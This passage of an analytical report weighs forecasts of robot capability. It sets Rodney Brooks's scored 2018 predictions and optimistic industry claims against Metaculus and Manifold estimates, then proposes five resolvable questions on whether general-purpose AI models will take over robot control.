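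Brooks thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. This challenges Isola's argument that robots could gain intelligence through an update, although an update would avoid the wait for new machines. Where new machines are needed, Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, point out that factories would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight.

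Brooks has also published dated predictions and scored them every year since 2018. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives his verdicts as of mid-2026:

| What he predicted in 2018 | His date | His verdict in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, since Waymo aims for only ten major cities in 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one |
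| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Laboratory demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that gets around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No demonstration yet, so the product dates may be too early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Undecided |

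In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks's scoring favours him in one respect. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 fails only if it happens sooner, so a delay of any length counts as a success, and a prediction of "no earlier than 2100" would have earned the same marks. He did worse on predictions with a latest date, which are a harder test. The weekly tourist flights to the edge of space that he predicted by 2026 have not happened, and he says his prediction that a city will ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger.

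Brooks also missed some fast developments. He expected a "next big thing" in AI from 2023 onwards and got the year right, but did not foresee that it would be language models.

The companies that sell robots, or the chips inside them, have been far more optimistic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability within the year. In late November, the best language model that Artificial Analysis tested still failed 39 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid. Elon Musk expects Tesla's Optimus to go on public sale by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000.

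Holson and the mathematics panel underestimated how soon AI would succeed in controlled settings. Huang expected general ability too soon, and even Brooks expected products somewhat too soon. These forecasts are few and hand-picked, but the difference is a reason to ask separate questions about demonstrations and products.

### What forecasters expect now

Metaculus pools the estimates of volunteer forecasters, and Manifold lets people bet play money on similar questions. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...* requires the robot to be able to learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* has the same deadline but requires reliability at household chores.

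| What is forecast | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 (Metaculus) | 45% in October 2025 | 74% in July 2026 |
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 (Manifold) | 67% in January 2025 | 49% in December 2025 |
| Arrival of a reliable, general household robot (Metaculus) | August 2032, as of October 2025 | April 2032, as of November 2025 |
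| Robot on public sale that can safely change a nappy unaided (Metaculus) | July 2041, as of October 2025 | July 2041, as of November 2025 |

All of these estimates predate GPT-6 Astra. The two household-robot forecasts disagree more than they seem to. If the Metaculus range of March 2029 to December 2037 covers the middle half of the forecast, it implies a roughly 30% chance of arrival before 2030, compared with 49% on Manifold a month later.

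The 74% also needs careful reading, because a cheap robot that learned a few tasks from single videos, and did them badly, might be enough for a "yes". Metaculus lists among the reasons for a "yes" that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, and that the resolution criteria are uncertain. Skild AI's S1 already learns some tasks from a single video. Buyers would want more than this, and Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market even at about $20,000.

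As of October 2025, the Metaculus question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had a central estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Factories shipped about 16,000 humanoids of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 64,000 a year. Even if all of them had gone to homes, annual sales would have to grow about 2.4-fold in each of the next four years to reach the 3.47 million total.

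Forecasts made since Astra's release come mostly from people in the industry, such as the Unitree founder's prediction about GPT-7. 虎嗅 reported on October 22 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised a demonstration of an OpenAI humanoid in 2027. It also reported that most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general and robot models to divide the work. Many of them build robot models, so they have a stake in the answer.

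None of these forecasts includes a probability, and only the IROS view concerns which kind of model will be in control. The Metaculus and Manifold questions are about when capable robots will arrive, and a cheap, reliable household robot could run on GPT-7, a successor to π0.7, or both.

### Five questions with clear answers

Each of the following questions has a deadline, a measure and a threshold, and a "yes" would favour one of the three outcomes.

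| Question | Position in late 2026 | "Yes" favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. On December 1, 2027, will at least six of the ten top-rated policies in the Robot Intelligence Index be general-purpose models that use no network trained separately for robots? | Language models rank first and second | Absorption |
| 2. By December 31, 2027, will a general-purpose model under direct control succeed in at least half its attempts at the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, at three minutes or less per completed task? | One in ten, at about 30 minutes | Absorption |
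| 3. In the first test published in 2027 with at least 500 attempts per system on RoboDojo, will a general-purpose model that supervises a trained policy beat the same model working alone by at least ten percentage points? | 22 points ahead, with 50 attempts per system | Division of labour |
| 4. By December 31, 2028, will one robot model, with no general-purpose model connected and no retraining between tasks, do five of Holson's second-round tasks at least eight times in ten, in a home its developer has never used? | Separately fine-tuned policies averaged 52% on the first round | Robot-model generalisation |
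| 5. Of the robot arms installed in 2029 that use cameras to choose their movements, will more than half be controlled by a general-purpose model or by programs it wrote? | No public count | Absorption |

The first question needs the product rule to decide which models count as general-purpose. It also needs a fallback, such as the last ranking published under the current index, in case Playground changes that index. A developer could fill several places with variants of one model, so a stricter version would count only each developer's best model.

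For the second question, the time per completed task has to include the model's thinking time. At today's three minutes per attempt, a success rate of one half would give six minutes per completed task, so meeting the threshold requires attempts to be twice as fast and to succeed more often. Playground's faster projection reaches three minutes within a year and its slower one does not, so the answer would also help show which projection was right.

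The third question requires 500 attempts because the September result was imprecise. The measured gap was 22 points, but with 50 attempts per system the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4 to 40. With 500 per system, the margin of error shrinks to about six points either way, small enough to distinguish a ten-point lead from no lead. The supervised policy should also be the best one available at the time, because a weak one could make the combined system look useless when the problem was the policy itself.

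For the fourth question, requiring an unfamiliar home is easier to enforce than requiring an untrained task, because a tester can't verify a company's claim that it never trained on a task. The rules should also forbid remote human help. Brooks had difficulty scoring Waymo because its staff can send commands to cars that most passengers regard as driverless. Somebody independent would have to watch the attempts, since Holson has dropped his requirement for videos at normal speed because companies wouldn't comply.

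The fifth question measures absorption most directly, but it is the hardest to resolve because the usual counts of robot installations are broken down by country, industry and application, not by the model in control. Resolving it would require surveying a random sample of buyers, and 400 answers would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The question covers only arms that use cameras because most industrial robots follow scripts. Without that restriction, the answer would almost certainly be "no", whichever kind of AI model was more widely used.

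Homes will probably have too few robots for such a survey by 2029. A forecaster could instead use Rivière and Denain's five stages and ask when kitchen cleaning will move from "significant limits in lab" to "pilot deployment", which they define as real use in a limited area or role. The answer would favour none of the three outcomes, but it would show how soon the choice of model begins to matter to households.

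The first and third questions could also both resolve "yes". General models would then lead the ranking and still gain from a trained policy underneath, a division of labour in which the general model was the stronger part.

According to Alexander, getting probabilities for questions like these used to take a team of expert forecasters several weeks and thousands of dollars. AI forecasters can now answer ordinary questions at least as well. It is still unclear whether they can handle conditional questions, which would interest a robotics company most. For example, a company might ask how the answer to the fifth question would change if a general-purpose model passed the second test.
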